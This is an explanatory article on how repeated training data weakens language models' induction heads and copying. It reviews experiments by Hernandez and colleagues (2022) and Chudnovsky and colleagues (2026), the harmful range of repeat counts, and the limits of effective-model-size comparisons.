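# How repeated training data damages induction heads and copying in language models

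## Repeated text in training data and the circuit that copies

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, mostly from the web, in which many passages appear more than once. Researchers studying the internals of trained models have found a small mechanism that copies text from earlier in a passage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured how repeated training text affects both that mechanism and the model as a whole.

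A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and works with a fixed list of them. The surname "Dursley" from Harry Potter, for example, breaks into three tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". At every position in a training text, the model outputs a probability for each token on the list. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average penalty is called the loss, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss.

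Loss on the training text can be misleading because a model can lower it by memorisation, which means predicting a training text from what is stored in the weights, in a way that does not carry over to new text. Researchers therefore keep some text out of training and report the held-out loss, which is the average prediction error on that text. An epoch is one full pass through the training collection. In a single-epoch run, the model trains on each document once, unless the collection contains another copy of it.

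### How text comes to be repeated

Many documents have copies elsewhere in the training data. Hernandez and colleagues distinguish accidental repeats from deliberate ones. The accidental repeats survive deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies from a corpus. Deduplication is never perfect and can leave behind copies of sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. A filter that compares whole documents will miss a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages, and a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a copy with a changed date. Websites also repeat boilerplate (licence terms, cookie notices, navigation menus) across many pages of otherwise original text.

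Developers also repeat some text on purpose. Wikipedia and books are small compared with the open web, and a developer who considers them better written or more reliable may want them to influence the model more than their size would allow. The simplest way to do this is to train on them several times and on everything else once.

Three quantities describe either case. The repeated pool is the set of distinct documents that the model trains on more than once. The repeat count is the number of times each of those documents appears. The repeated-token fraction is the share of all training tokens that comes from the pool, counting every copy. Suppose a run uses 10 billion tokens, and a pool of 50 million tokens appears 20 times. The pool then supplies 1 billion tokens, so the repeated-token fraction is 10%, although the pool makes up only about 0.6% of the distinct text.

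### Two kinds of repetition

All of this is across-training repetition, meaning that the same text appears in separate training examples. For example, the same software licence might appear once at the top of each of ten thousand code files, with each file a separate training example. When the model reaches the nine-thousandth file, that file has no earlier copy of the licence to copy from, so the model can only continue the text if it has memorised the licence in its weights.

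Within-context repetition occurs when the same words recur inside one passage that the model reads at once (its context), as in "The Vornholt bridge closed in March. Repairs to the Vorn...". The name is invented, so a model could not have memorised it, but the model can still easily predict "holt" by copying it from the first sentence.

A page that is duplicated many times in the training data may also repeat phrases within itself. Confusing these two kinds of repetition leads to mistakes about the effects of repeated data. Training on the same documents a hundred times gives a model no more practice at copying per example, because each example still contains only one copy of its document. If a model predicts the second copy of a famous paragraph well in a test, it may have copied the first or recalled the paragraph from training, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

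### How the copying circuit works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Most layers have two parts, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that works on each position separately and a set of attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads as moving information by reading from the vector at one position and writing to the vector at another.

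A head does this with three vectors that it computes from what each position holds. The current position supplies a query, and every position up to and including the current one supplies a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then adds the values, in those proportions, to the current position. The queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while the values determine what information it moves. These two parts are separate, so either could in principle fail without the other.

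An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after reading "D urs ley ... D urs", the head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts "ley". It depends on another attention head in an earlier layer.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head reads, at every position, from the position immediately before. It leaves a mark there that records the predecessor. The vector at "ley" now holds "ley" and also the information "comes after urs".
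2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "urs", and keys from the marks. The best match is the position marked "comes after urs", which is the earlier "ley".
3. The head carries the identity of that token back to the current position, and this raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head's keys come from tokens shifted one place back. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and in effect does nothing. The circuit does not store which token tends to follow which, so it also works on sequences of random tokens.

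Real induction heads only partly fit the simple account. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention pattern in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. The idealised pattern avoided 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching avoided about 65%, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second design for the circuit, in which the first head fetches the position of the earlier occurrence and the second head attends to the position after it.

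### Why one layer is not enough

Before any attention, the vector at the first "ley" contains nothing about the preceding "urs". A head in the first layer scores that position only by comparing "ley" with the current token, so it cannot tell a "ley" that followed "urs" from one that followed something else. An earlier head must first add that information to the vector. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason, noting that the second occurrence of a token and the token to be copied initially share no information.

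*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) restates the bound as a requirement that the number of heads times their dimension times the numerical precision grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A one-layer transformer of fixed size will therefore fail on long enough texts, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also states.

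One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model without MLPs as a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A ... B, then C", in which an earlier A and a current token B raise the probability of C. This description is slightly idealised, since the other tokens in the context compete for the head's attention. In copying, C is the same as A or close to it. For example, if "ley" occurred earlier and the current token is "urs", a head can raise the probability of "ley". It does so because the model learned in training that "ley" plausibly follows "urs", regardless of what came before "ley" in this particular text. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads were substantially engaged in this kind of copying.

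This crude method makes predictable errors. A single head that raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because where it reads is determined separately from what it promotes. The method is of little use on random tokens, because the model has learned no statistics about which token plausibly follows which. Random sequences are therefore useful for detecting induction heads, and the standard measurement uses them.

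### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). The prefix-matching score measures the first. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it out for a random sequence of n tokens that appears twice in a row:

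$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha\big(i,\; i-(n-1)\big)$$

Here α(i, j) is the head's attention weight from position i back to position j. If the repeated text is the six tokens "tin of nine rose up ham", the first copy fills positions 1 to 6 and the second fills 7 to 12. The sum runs over the second copy. The last row below gives attention weights for an imaginary head.

| Current position | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
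|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | tin | of | nine | rose | up | ham |
| Target position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Token at the target | of | nine | rose | up | ham | tin |
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The weights add up to 4.8, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.8. A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current position would score about 0.11. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 0, and so would one that attended to the earlier copy of the current token itself, since it would be one place short of the target. (The appendix of Olsson and colleagues describes the target as the token that preceded the earlier occurrence. That is a slip, and their main definition has the head attend to the token that induction would suggest comes next.)

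Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens four times over and averaged across ten such sequences, while Aoyama and colleagues used 50 tokens twice, so raw scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to a model that handles both speech and text, and finds a similar distribution of prefix-matching heads for speech and text tokens.

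The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition, since a head could attend to the right place without copying anything useful from it. Aoyama and colleagues found a high correlation between this score and a measure of how much the head's output promotes the right token. However, they found it in models in ordinary training, and it may not hold under every kind of damage.

### When the heads form, and what they do for the model

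Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training to study in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts late tokens in a context than early ones. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap stayed below 0.15 nats at first, jumped to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and hardly changed afterwards. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

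Individual predictions changed as expected from a copying circuit. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads and the jump in in-context learning may have a common cause. The window may be when a model first learns to combine layers, and induction heads may be just one product of that. To test the link, they altered the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with its predecessor, which gives a one-layer model information it normally lacks. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In another experiment, they deleted heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without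 MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

They ran no such deletions on the large models, which have many more heads and where testing each one takes a lot of compute, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training. They accordingly rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and merely correlational in large ones. Later work has narrowed the claim further. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of heads performs in-context learning when a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The link between induction heads and literal copying matters most for repeated data, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for a link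 to in-context learning in general.

Later work supports the finding that induction heads form abruptly, though at different points in training. Aoyama and colleagues found that context size and the number of examples per training step predict when the heads form, and that model size makes no significant difference. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which used frequent snapshots of a 14-million-parameter model, reports that as the heads form, repeated tokens in different sequences suddenly begin to influence one another's predictions, while non-repeated tokens show no such change.

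The evidence suggests that induction heads come from repetition within a context rather than across training. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many of their training passages contained a recurring pair of adjacent tokens, holding the other settings fixed. More such passages gave stronger induction heads, and when only 30% of passages contained such a pair, the heads did not form. Each model made a single pass through its data, so repetition across training played no part. The models of Olsson and colleagues also never trained on the same data twice, yet every model with at least two layers still formed induction heads.

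## How much a small, heavily repeated share of data costs

Using a tenth of a training run for extra copies of text that the model has already trained on can harm the model as well as waste that tenth. If the copies merely had no effect, the model would do about as well as one that stopped training 10% earlier. Its loss would be only slightly higher, because loss falls slowly with more training. For some ways of arranging the copies, the measured increase in loss is much larger.

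### The experiments of 2022

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of many sizes, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main series, 90% of the tokens came from documents that the model trained on once. The other 10% came from a small pool of documents, sampled from the same collection, that the model trained on repeatedly. The researchers held the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool, which determined how many times it was repeated.

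| Repeated pool (tokens) | Repeat count | Distinct text, as a share of the 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 91% |
| 100 million | 100 | 90.1% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 90.01% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 90.001% |

The last column shows why the design works. Going from 100 repeats to 10,000 leaves the amount of distinct text almost unchanged, so a shortage of text can't explain a difference in loss between those two runs. The runs differ only in how concentrated the repetition is.

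They also ran series with other fractions of repeated tokens, from 3% to 90%. The held-out text came from the same collection but contained none of the repeated documents, so a model could not do better on the test by reciting them.

A difference in loss, such as 0.05 nats, is hard to judge by itself. Hernandez and colleagues therefore translated losses into effective model size, which is the size of a model trained without repetition that would score the same on a given measure. They fitted a curve of loss against model size using only runs without repeats, then read off the size at which the curve matched a damaged run's loss. If doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 5%, a run whose loss is about 5% too high has an effective size of half its real one. The conversion works for any score that improves smoothly with size, including a score for copying.

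In their best-known result, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters (the network's weights) perform like one about half its size. The abstract gives the equivalent size as 400 million parameters, while the body of the paper reports a loss nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. The two figures are compatible, since a model somewhat larger than 340 million parameters would have a slightly lower loss.

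The loss of fresh text is too small to explain this damage. Without the repeated tenth, the run would still have 90 billion fresh tokens, and losing 10 billion of 100 billion tokens doesn't halve the effective size of an 800-million-parameter model.

### The harmful middle range

The loss was highest when data was repeated an intermediate number of times. Repeating data a few times did little damage, and, more surprisingly, so did repeating it a very large number of times.

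Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range, such as 100 passes over 100 million tokens, a model can memorise the pool but has to use a large part of its capacity to do so. With 10 passes over a billion tokens, the pool is too big and each document is repeated too rarely for the model to memorise it, so the model treats the pool much like any other text. With 10,000 passes over a million tokens, the model can memorise the whole pool using little of its capacity. The loss curves alone can't establish this hypothesis, but it fits well with the observation that the damage peaks at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated documents approaches zero, when it has nearly finished memorising them. A developer can watch for this during training by tracking the loss on suspected repeats separately.

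The range depends on model size. At 122 repeats, the small models' losses stayed close to the straight line that loss normally follows when plotted against model size on logarithmic axes. Above roughly 100 million parameters, the losses moved away from the line. Developers commonly test a data mixture on small models and extrapolate, so a mixture could look harmless in every small-model trial and then fail at the size they care about.

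### Double descent

In double descent, error falls, rises and falls again as model size, data or training time grows. In these experiments it appears most clearly in the learning curves, which plot held-out loss during training. Hernandez and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with 90% of the tokens repeated, and for several sizes of the repeated pool, the held-out loss fell, rose in the middle of training, then fell again. With 50% of the tokens repeated, the loss held at a long plateau instead of rising.

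A natural explanation is that early in training, the repeated documents teach the model about language in general, just as fresh ones would. Later the model would start to learn those particular documents, and its predictions on new text would get worse. Once it had memorised them, its loss on them would be close to zero, so they would have almost no further effect on the weights. The fresh documents would then account for nearly all of the remaining learning, and the held-out loss would fall again.

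The term also covers the pattern across finished runs, where the final loss rises and then falls as the repeat count goes up. The two patterns are easy to confuse. A finished run can have a high loss because it ended near the top of its bump, or because it spent so long on the bump that it had too little training left to recover. In both cases the learning curve may look normal at the end, so someone who checks only the final loss sees a model slightly worse than expected.

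### Python code and fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues also found this effect in models trained on Python code. With half of the tokens repeated, they again saw a harmful range of repeat counts that shifted with model size, though the fit was noisier than for text.

They also took the models trained on ordinary text and tested them on Python code, which was outside the main training distribution. Repeated data reduced the models' effective size slightly more on code than on held-out text, mainly in runs where repeats made up at least half of the training.

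To test whether later training could repair the damage, researchers fine-tuned a damaged 800-million-parameter model, continuing its training on new material, in this case Python. The model came from the worst part of the range, where half the training tokens were repeated and effective size had fallen about tenfold. Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage, but the model's effective size was still smaller than that of a model trained on Python from scratch, by a factor of about 1.6. It also did worse than a model fine-tuned after clean pre-training, and it forgot the repeated documents during fine-tuning.

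Pre-training on a large body of text normally helps a model learn a new kind of text, but here the pre-trained model did worse than one trained from scratch. Half of its pre-training tokens were repeats, at the most damaging repeat count, so this result gives no reason to expect the same from the 10% runs.

### Where the harmful range lies

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula to each edge of the harmful range, defining the edges as the repeat counts where the damage is half of its maximum. They pooled the results from repeated-token fractions between 3% and 90%. Both formulas have the form

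$$E = k\,N^{a}$$

where E is the repeat count and N is the number of parameters. The left edge, with fewer repeats, has k = 4.2 × 10⁶ and a = −0.56. The right edge has k = 5.1 × 10⁷ and a = −0.50. Because the exponents are negative, larger models reach the harmful range at fewer repeats.

For the 800-million-parameter model this gives a range from about 43 repeats to about 1,800, so the run with 100 repeats lies well inside it. For a model with 200 billion parameters, somewhat larger than GPT-3, the left edge works out as

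$$E = 4.2\times10^{6}\times(2\times10^{11})^{-0.56}\approx 2$$

and the right edge as about 114. Taken at face value, training such a model on Wikipedia twice would already bring it to the edge of serious damage. The paper does suggest that builders of models on the scale of GPT-3 should take care not to overfit their high-quality sources.

It also warns that the fit holds the total number of training tokens constant, and that the range would shift for models trained on a number of tokens chosen to suit their size. These warnings deserve more weight than the number 2, because a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens would get half a token per parameter, and no developer trains a model that way. The extrapolation also goes 250 times beyond the 800-million-parameter model.

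### A new measurement with scaled budgets

Around the time of the 2022 paper, researchers at DeepMind worked out how best to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. Their rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they built to test it, is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, the 800-million-parameter model needed 16 billion tokens, but it was trained on 100 billion. Smaller models exceeded the rule by even more.

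Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with budgets that follow the Chinchilla rule. They trained six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 design. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a web corpus whose makers had already removed many duplicates. For most sizes they tried several training lengths, from a quarter of the Chinchilla budget to four times it. The paper makes two mistakes about the 2022 experiment. It describes the larger models as undertrained, but a model with 125 tokens per parameter is overtrained by the Chinchilla rule. Its introduction also gives the 2022 budget as 300 billion tokens, although a later section has the correct 100 billion.

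As in 2022, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool. The pool's documents did not overlap with the rest of the training text, and their copies were scattered at random through the run. The pool was repeated up to 20,000 times. For the smallest model on the standard budget, 20,000 repeats would leave a pool of only about 3,400 tokens, or a few web pages. Each combination of model size and budget also had a baseline run with no repeats, and every comparison used about 150 million tokens of held-out text.

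Across 25 combinations of size and training length, the held-out loss was again worst at an intermediate repeat count. The worst run in each series had a loss 1.0% to 4.2% above its baseline, with a median of 3.1%. Its loss was also 0.7% to 2.7% above that of whichever end of the series was higher, the run without repeats or the run with the most. So the models recover only partly at very high repeat counts, and some of the curves are rather flat there.

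The peak moved to fewer repeats as the models grew. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted it with

$$R = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

where R is the most damaging repeat count. The exponent is close to −1, so a model ten times the size reaches its worst point at about a ninth of the repeats. In the table, the repeat counts and pool sizes follow from this formula. The last column gives the compute-equivalent loss that they measured, which is the share of training compute wasted, judged by how little compute a repetition-free run needs to reach the same held-out loss.

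| Parameters | Training tokens | Most damaging repeat count | Pool at that count (tokens) | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 1,360 | 50,000 | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 980 | 98,000 | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 1.26 billion | 750 | 170,000 | 0.21 |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 520 | 360,000 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 320 | 950,000 | 0.26 |
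| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 150 | 4.7 million | 0.33 |

The worst run of the largest model did only as well as a clean run with about two thirds of the compute. If the repeated tenth of the training data had simply been wasted, the figure in the last column would be about 0.10 in every row. The actual figures are two to three times that, and the excess is the best available estimate of the harm the copies do beyond displacing fresh data.

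The damage occurs at roughly the same number of repeats in the 2022 and 2026 results. For a 34-million-parameter model, the 2022 formulas give a harmful range of about 250 to 8,700 repeats, and Chudnovsky and colleagues found the peak near 1,400. For 344 million parameters, the range is about 70 to 2,750 and the peak is near 155. The ranges are wide, so this is a loose test, but the two groups used very different amounts of text. At 1,400 repeats, the pool of repeated text would hold 7 million tokens in the 2022 design, compared with about 50,000 in the 2026 design.

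Chudnovsky and colleagues also found that training a model for longer hardly changed the repeat count at which the harm peaked. At a fixed repeat count, a run four times as long has a pool of repeated data four times as large. If the harm came simply from the pool filling the model's capacity, we would expect pool size to matter more, and a longer run to need more repeats to reach its worst point.

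The slopes agree less well, at −0.96 against roughly −0.5. Part of the gap may come from how one counts parameters. The newer models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back take up 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters and about half of the largest model's. Without those tables, the smallest and largest models differ in size by a factor of 34 instead of 10, and the slope between their two peaks is about −0.62.

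### Why a small loss gap becomes a large compute gap

A loss 3% too high and a third of the compute wasted sound like descriptions of different experiments. The link is the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to their six baselines on the standard budget:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

Here L is the held-out loss and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss would remain even with unlimited compute. The constant 2.365 is an estimate of that remaining loss, and training can reduce only the loss above it.

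For the model with 344 million parameters, the calculation runs like this.

1. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, so 344 million parameters and 6.88 billion tokens need about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations.
2. At that compute, the curve gives a loss of 2.365 + 0.564 = 2.929 nats for a run without repeats.
3. Suppose that repeats raise the loss to 3.005 nats. This is an increase of 0.076 nats, or 2.6%.
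4. The part above the floor has gone from 0.564 to 0.640, an increase of about 13%.
5. To find the compute at which a clean run has this loss, divide 0.564 by 0.640 and raise the result to the power 1/0.317, or about 3.15. The answer is 0.67.

Subtracting the loss floor turns the 2.6% gap into 13% of the remaining loss. Because that loss falls so slowly as compute increases, 13% of it corresponds to a third of the compute. The same arithmetic applies to any small change in loss, so a new training method that lowered the loss by 2.6% would look just as impressive in units of compute.

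The paper's claim that damage grows with model size holds when damage is measured in compute, but not when it is measured in nats. The curve puts the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, about 2.45 nats above the floor, and working backwards from its compute-equivalent loss of 0.19 gives an increase of about 0.17 nats, or 3.5%. This is more than twice the increase in nats for the largest model. The larger model wastes more compute because it has less loss left to remove, so each hundredth of a nat takes more compute to recover. Compute is probably the measure that matters to someone paying for the training run, but it isn't the right measure of how badly the model's predictions suffer.

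The result also depends on the floor, which is hard to estimate from six runs when the formula has three free parameters. On the paper's own curve, smaller models are much further from the floor than the largest model, so an error in the floor affects the largest model most. The paper states the opposite, that smaller models are closer to the floor and therefore have the larger uncertainty. A rough check is to set the floor at 2.0 nats and draw a new curve through the smallest and largest baselines. The compute-equivalent loss then drops from 0.33 to about 0.28 for the largest model and rises from 0.19 to about 0.22 for the smallest. This is a deliberately large change, and the new curve fits the middle baselines worse than the original does. The waste stays well above 10%, but it grows much less with model size.

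The damage reported in 2022 looks larger than that reported in 2026, though the two are hard to compare. In 2022, an 800-million-parameter model performed like one half its size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which takes half the compute. In 2026, the worst 344-million-parameter run performed like one trained with two thirds of the compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of tokens shrinks with the model, so this corresponds to a model about 82% of the size, or roughly 280 million parameters. The 800-million-parameter model was larger and had over six times as many tokens per parameter, and nobody has separated the effects of these two differences.

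### How far the numbers reach

Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting once. Without repeated runs under different random seeds, they can't directly estimate how much the loss varies by chance, so a 1% peak in a single series might not mean much. The same shape appeared in series after series, which is better evidence than any one curve. They also reproduced the peak in a linear regression with duplicated data points, which makes it less likely that the peak is a quirk of one training set-up. They treat the shape as the solid finding and the compute figures as point estimates, which seems right. The loss rose by at most 4.2%, so "destroys" in the title is a strong word.

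The paper is also recent and has had limited review. Stanford's AI laboratory lists it as a workshop paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference (SAIL, 2026). Five workshops accepted it and one chose it for a talk, but it was not in the main conference, where reviewing is usually stricter.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of results for models as large as those people use. The biggest model in the 2026 experiments has 344 million parameters, and Chudnovsky and colleagues had the resources to train it at only one budget. They used one family of models and one corpus, kept the repeated-token fraction at 10%, and did not tune the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each model size.

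Their formula for the peak also breaks down for large models. It gives a worst case of two repeats at 30 billion parameters and less than one, which is meaningless, above about 62 billion. This happens because the repeated share is fixed at 10% of the training text. The most damaging pool grows roughly as the parameter count N to the power 1.84, while a Chinchilla budget grows only in proportion to N, so at some size the pool exceeds the tenth set aside for repeats. In the paper's own fit, the pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly slower than compute, although the paper describes it as growing faster. Chudnovsky and colleagues advise against using the formula as an exact predictor for very large models.

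Both formulas suggest that very few repeats would harm very large models, but neither group trained a model anywhere near that size. Chudnovsky and colleagues also cite work in which repeating an entire corpus up to about four times did almost no harm, which is some reason to doubt the extrapolation. A developer can't use these curves to decide whether a 200-billion-parameter model should train on Wikipedia twice.

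Duplication statistics usually leave out the number that matters most, which is how many times each document appears. Two corpora can each have 10% of their tokens in repeated documents, but depending on how often those documents repeat, training on one can waste almost no compute while training on the other wastes a third.

Both groups repeated documents exactly, but a count of exact copies may miss other repetition in a corpus. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, argues that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations of one another, act increasingly like exact copies. If so, the effective repeat count of a web page depends partly on the model trained on it, and a corpus clean enough for a small model could be quite repetitive for a large one.

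## Damage to copying and to induction heads

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that models damaged by repeated data copied text much worse than their held-out loss would suggest. In some runs, the models' induction heads were disproportionately weak too. Repeated data therefore does not simply make a model act like a smaller one, because the damaged model would then match the same smaller, clean model on every test. These findings tie repeated data to a particular mechanism, but the evidence for this link is uneven.

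### The copying test

To test copying, the researchers joined 11 copies of the first paragraph of Harry Potter, which is about 1,460 characters long, and measured a model's average loss over the whole sequence. A model that copies well has normal loss on the first copy and very little on the other ten. If its loss is 3 nats per token on the first copy and zero on the rest, the average is about 0.27 nats. A model that can't copy at all would average 3 nats.

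When 3% of training tokens were repeated at the most damaging repeat count, effective model size fell by a factor of up to 3 on the copying test and at most 1.15 on ordinary held-out text. At both extremes, a model with 300 million parameters would predict ordinary text like a 260-million-parameter model trained without repeated data, but copy like one with 100 million. Repetition damaged copying more than held-out loss at every repeated-token fraction tested, and the difference was large between 3% and 20%.

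The choice of passage is a small weakness. About a third of the training collection was books from the internet, and much of the rest was web text, so this paragraph was probably in the training data of many of the models. A clean model might have memorized it better than a damaged one, which would explain some of the gap on the test. Memorization seems unlikely to explain a factor of 3, but a passage of random tokens would have ruled it out.

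A second version of the test largely avoids this problem. The researchers measured the loss on each copy of the paragraph separately, in two-layer models with half of their training tokens repeated. For most of these models, the loss fell gradually as the number of earlier copies grew. At the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher and did not fall at all, even with ten earlier copies in the context.

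A model might do poorly on eleven copies of a long paragraph because the context is long, rather than because it copies badly. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with only the paragraph's first 125 characters, roughly its opening sentence. The damaged model still gained almost nothing from further copies. This is the clearest evidence that copying itself can fail, and it doesn't depend on converting results into an effective size. However, it comes from a tiny model trained with very heavy repetition.

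On ordinary held-out text, the advantage of late tokens over early ones also shrank at the worst repeat count, though less than copying did.

### Prefix matching in the heads

A model might fail to copy for many reasons, so Hernandez and colleagues also measured the induction heads directly, using the prefix-matching score. With 3% of tokens repeated, the score dropped by as much as if the models had shrunk by a factor of 1.47 on average. In their summary, they describe this as a 32% reduction in effective size (1/1.47 ≈ 0.68). Elsewhere they mention a twofold decrease at the same 3%, but this presumably describes one of the models in the average, so the average is safer to quote.

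The damage to prefix matching is smaller than the damage to copying. Copying suffered disproportionately at every repeated-token fraction, but prefix matching did so only at the lower fractions, and the paper calls the evidence for prefix matching less conclusive.

In one extreme case, a model with 1.5 million parameters, trained with half its tokens repeated, completely lost the ability to copy paragraphs. Hernandez and colleagues put its overall performance at that of a 30,000-parameter model and its prefix matching at that of a 2,000-parameter model. Both sizes are far below any model they trained, in a range that spanned about three orders of magnitude, with the largest near a billion parameters. The estimates show that both measures collapsed, but the ratio between them means little.

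At high repeated-token fractions, damage to copying and damage to prefix matching do not rise and fall together, which suggests that copying fails for some reason besides heads attending to the wrong place. The output half of the head, which the prefix-matching score does not measure, may also be damaged. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of a model back to the training examples behind them, compared a probe of the whole induction head with one that used only its attention pattern. The attention-only probe was worse at finding the examples that promote induction, so a head's attention pattern does not fully predict whether it copies.

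Copying may also depend on heads that score poorly on prefix matching. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads from a model, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly every head contributed a little. High prefix-matching scores are rarer. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. Repeated data could therefore harm copying in many heads that a search for high prefix-matching scores would miss.

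A single score for a whole model can also hide changes in individual heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*'s comparisons, the heads of a 14-million-parameter model mostly changed in the same direction. In a 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened considerably while others became stronger, so these changes would partly cancel out in an average over all heads.

### The problem with effective model size

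The factors of 3, 1.47 and 1.15 look directly comparable, but each comes from a different curve of score against size in the control models, which Hernandez and colleagues trained without repeats. For held-out loss they fitted a power law. For the copying test they read sizes off between neighbouring control models, because it was not obvious how the curve would continue beyond them. For prefix matching they fitted a straight line, apparently with model size on a logarithmic scale. Such a line has the form

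$$S = c + d\,\log_{10} N$$

where S is the score, N is the number of parameters and d is the improvement from making a model ten times larger. If repeated data lowers the score by ΔS, effective size falls by a factor of

$$10^{\Delta S/d}$$

The estimated reduction in effective size depends heavily on the slope d. Suppose repeated data lowers a score by 0.01. If a tenfold increase in size normally raises that score by 0.06, the drop counts as a 1.47-fold reduction in effective size. If a tenfold increase normally raises it by 0.30, the same drop counts as only a 1.08-fold reduction. A measure can therefore show "disproportionate" damage partly because clean models improve little on it as they grow.

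Prefix matching may be such a measure. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured induction scores (another name for prefix-matching scores) in 12 publicly released models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The scores were similar at all sizes. The highest score in each model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% of heads fell slightly. If scores fall with size, a damaged head's lower score would convert to a larger effective model size, which makes no sense. The control models of 2022 were mostly smaller and came from a single family, so the line relating their scores to size may well have been steeper. Still, applying the factor of 1.47 to other models requires first checking the slope of that line for those models.

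The comparison still has some value despite this objection. If repeated data only shrank a model, every measure would give the same effective size, whatever the slope of its curve, because each curve comes from clean models of known size. When the measures disagree, no clean model of any size behaves like the damaged one, and a shallow slope alone can't cause that disagreement.

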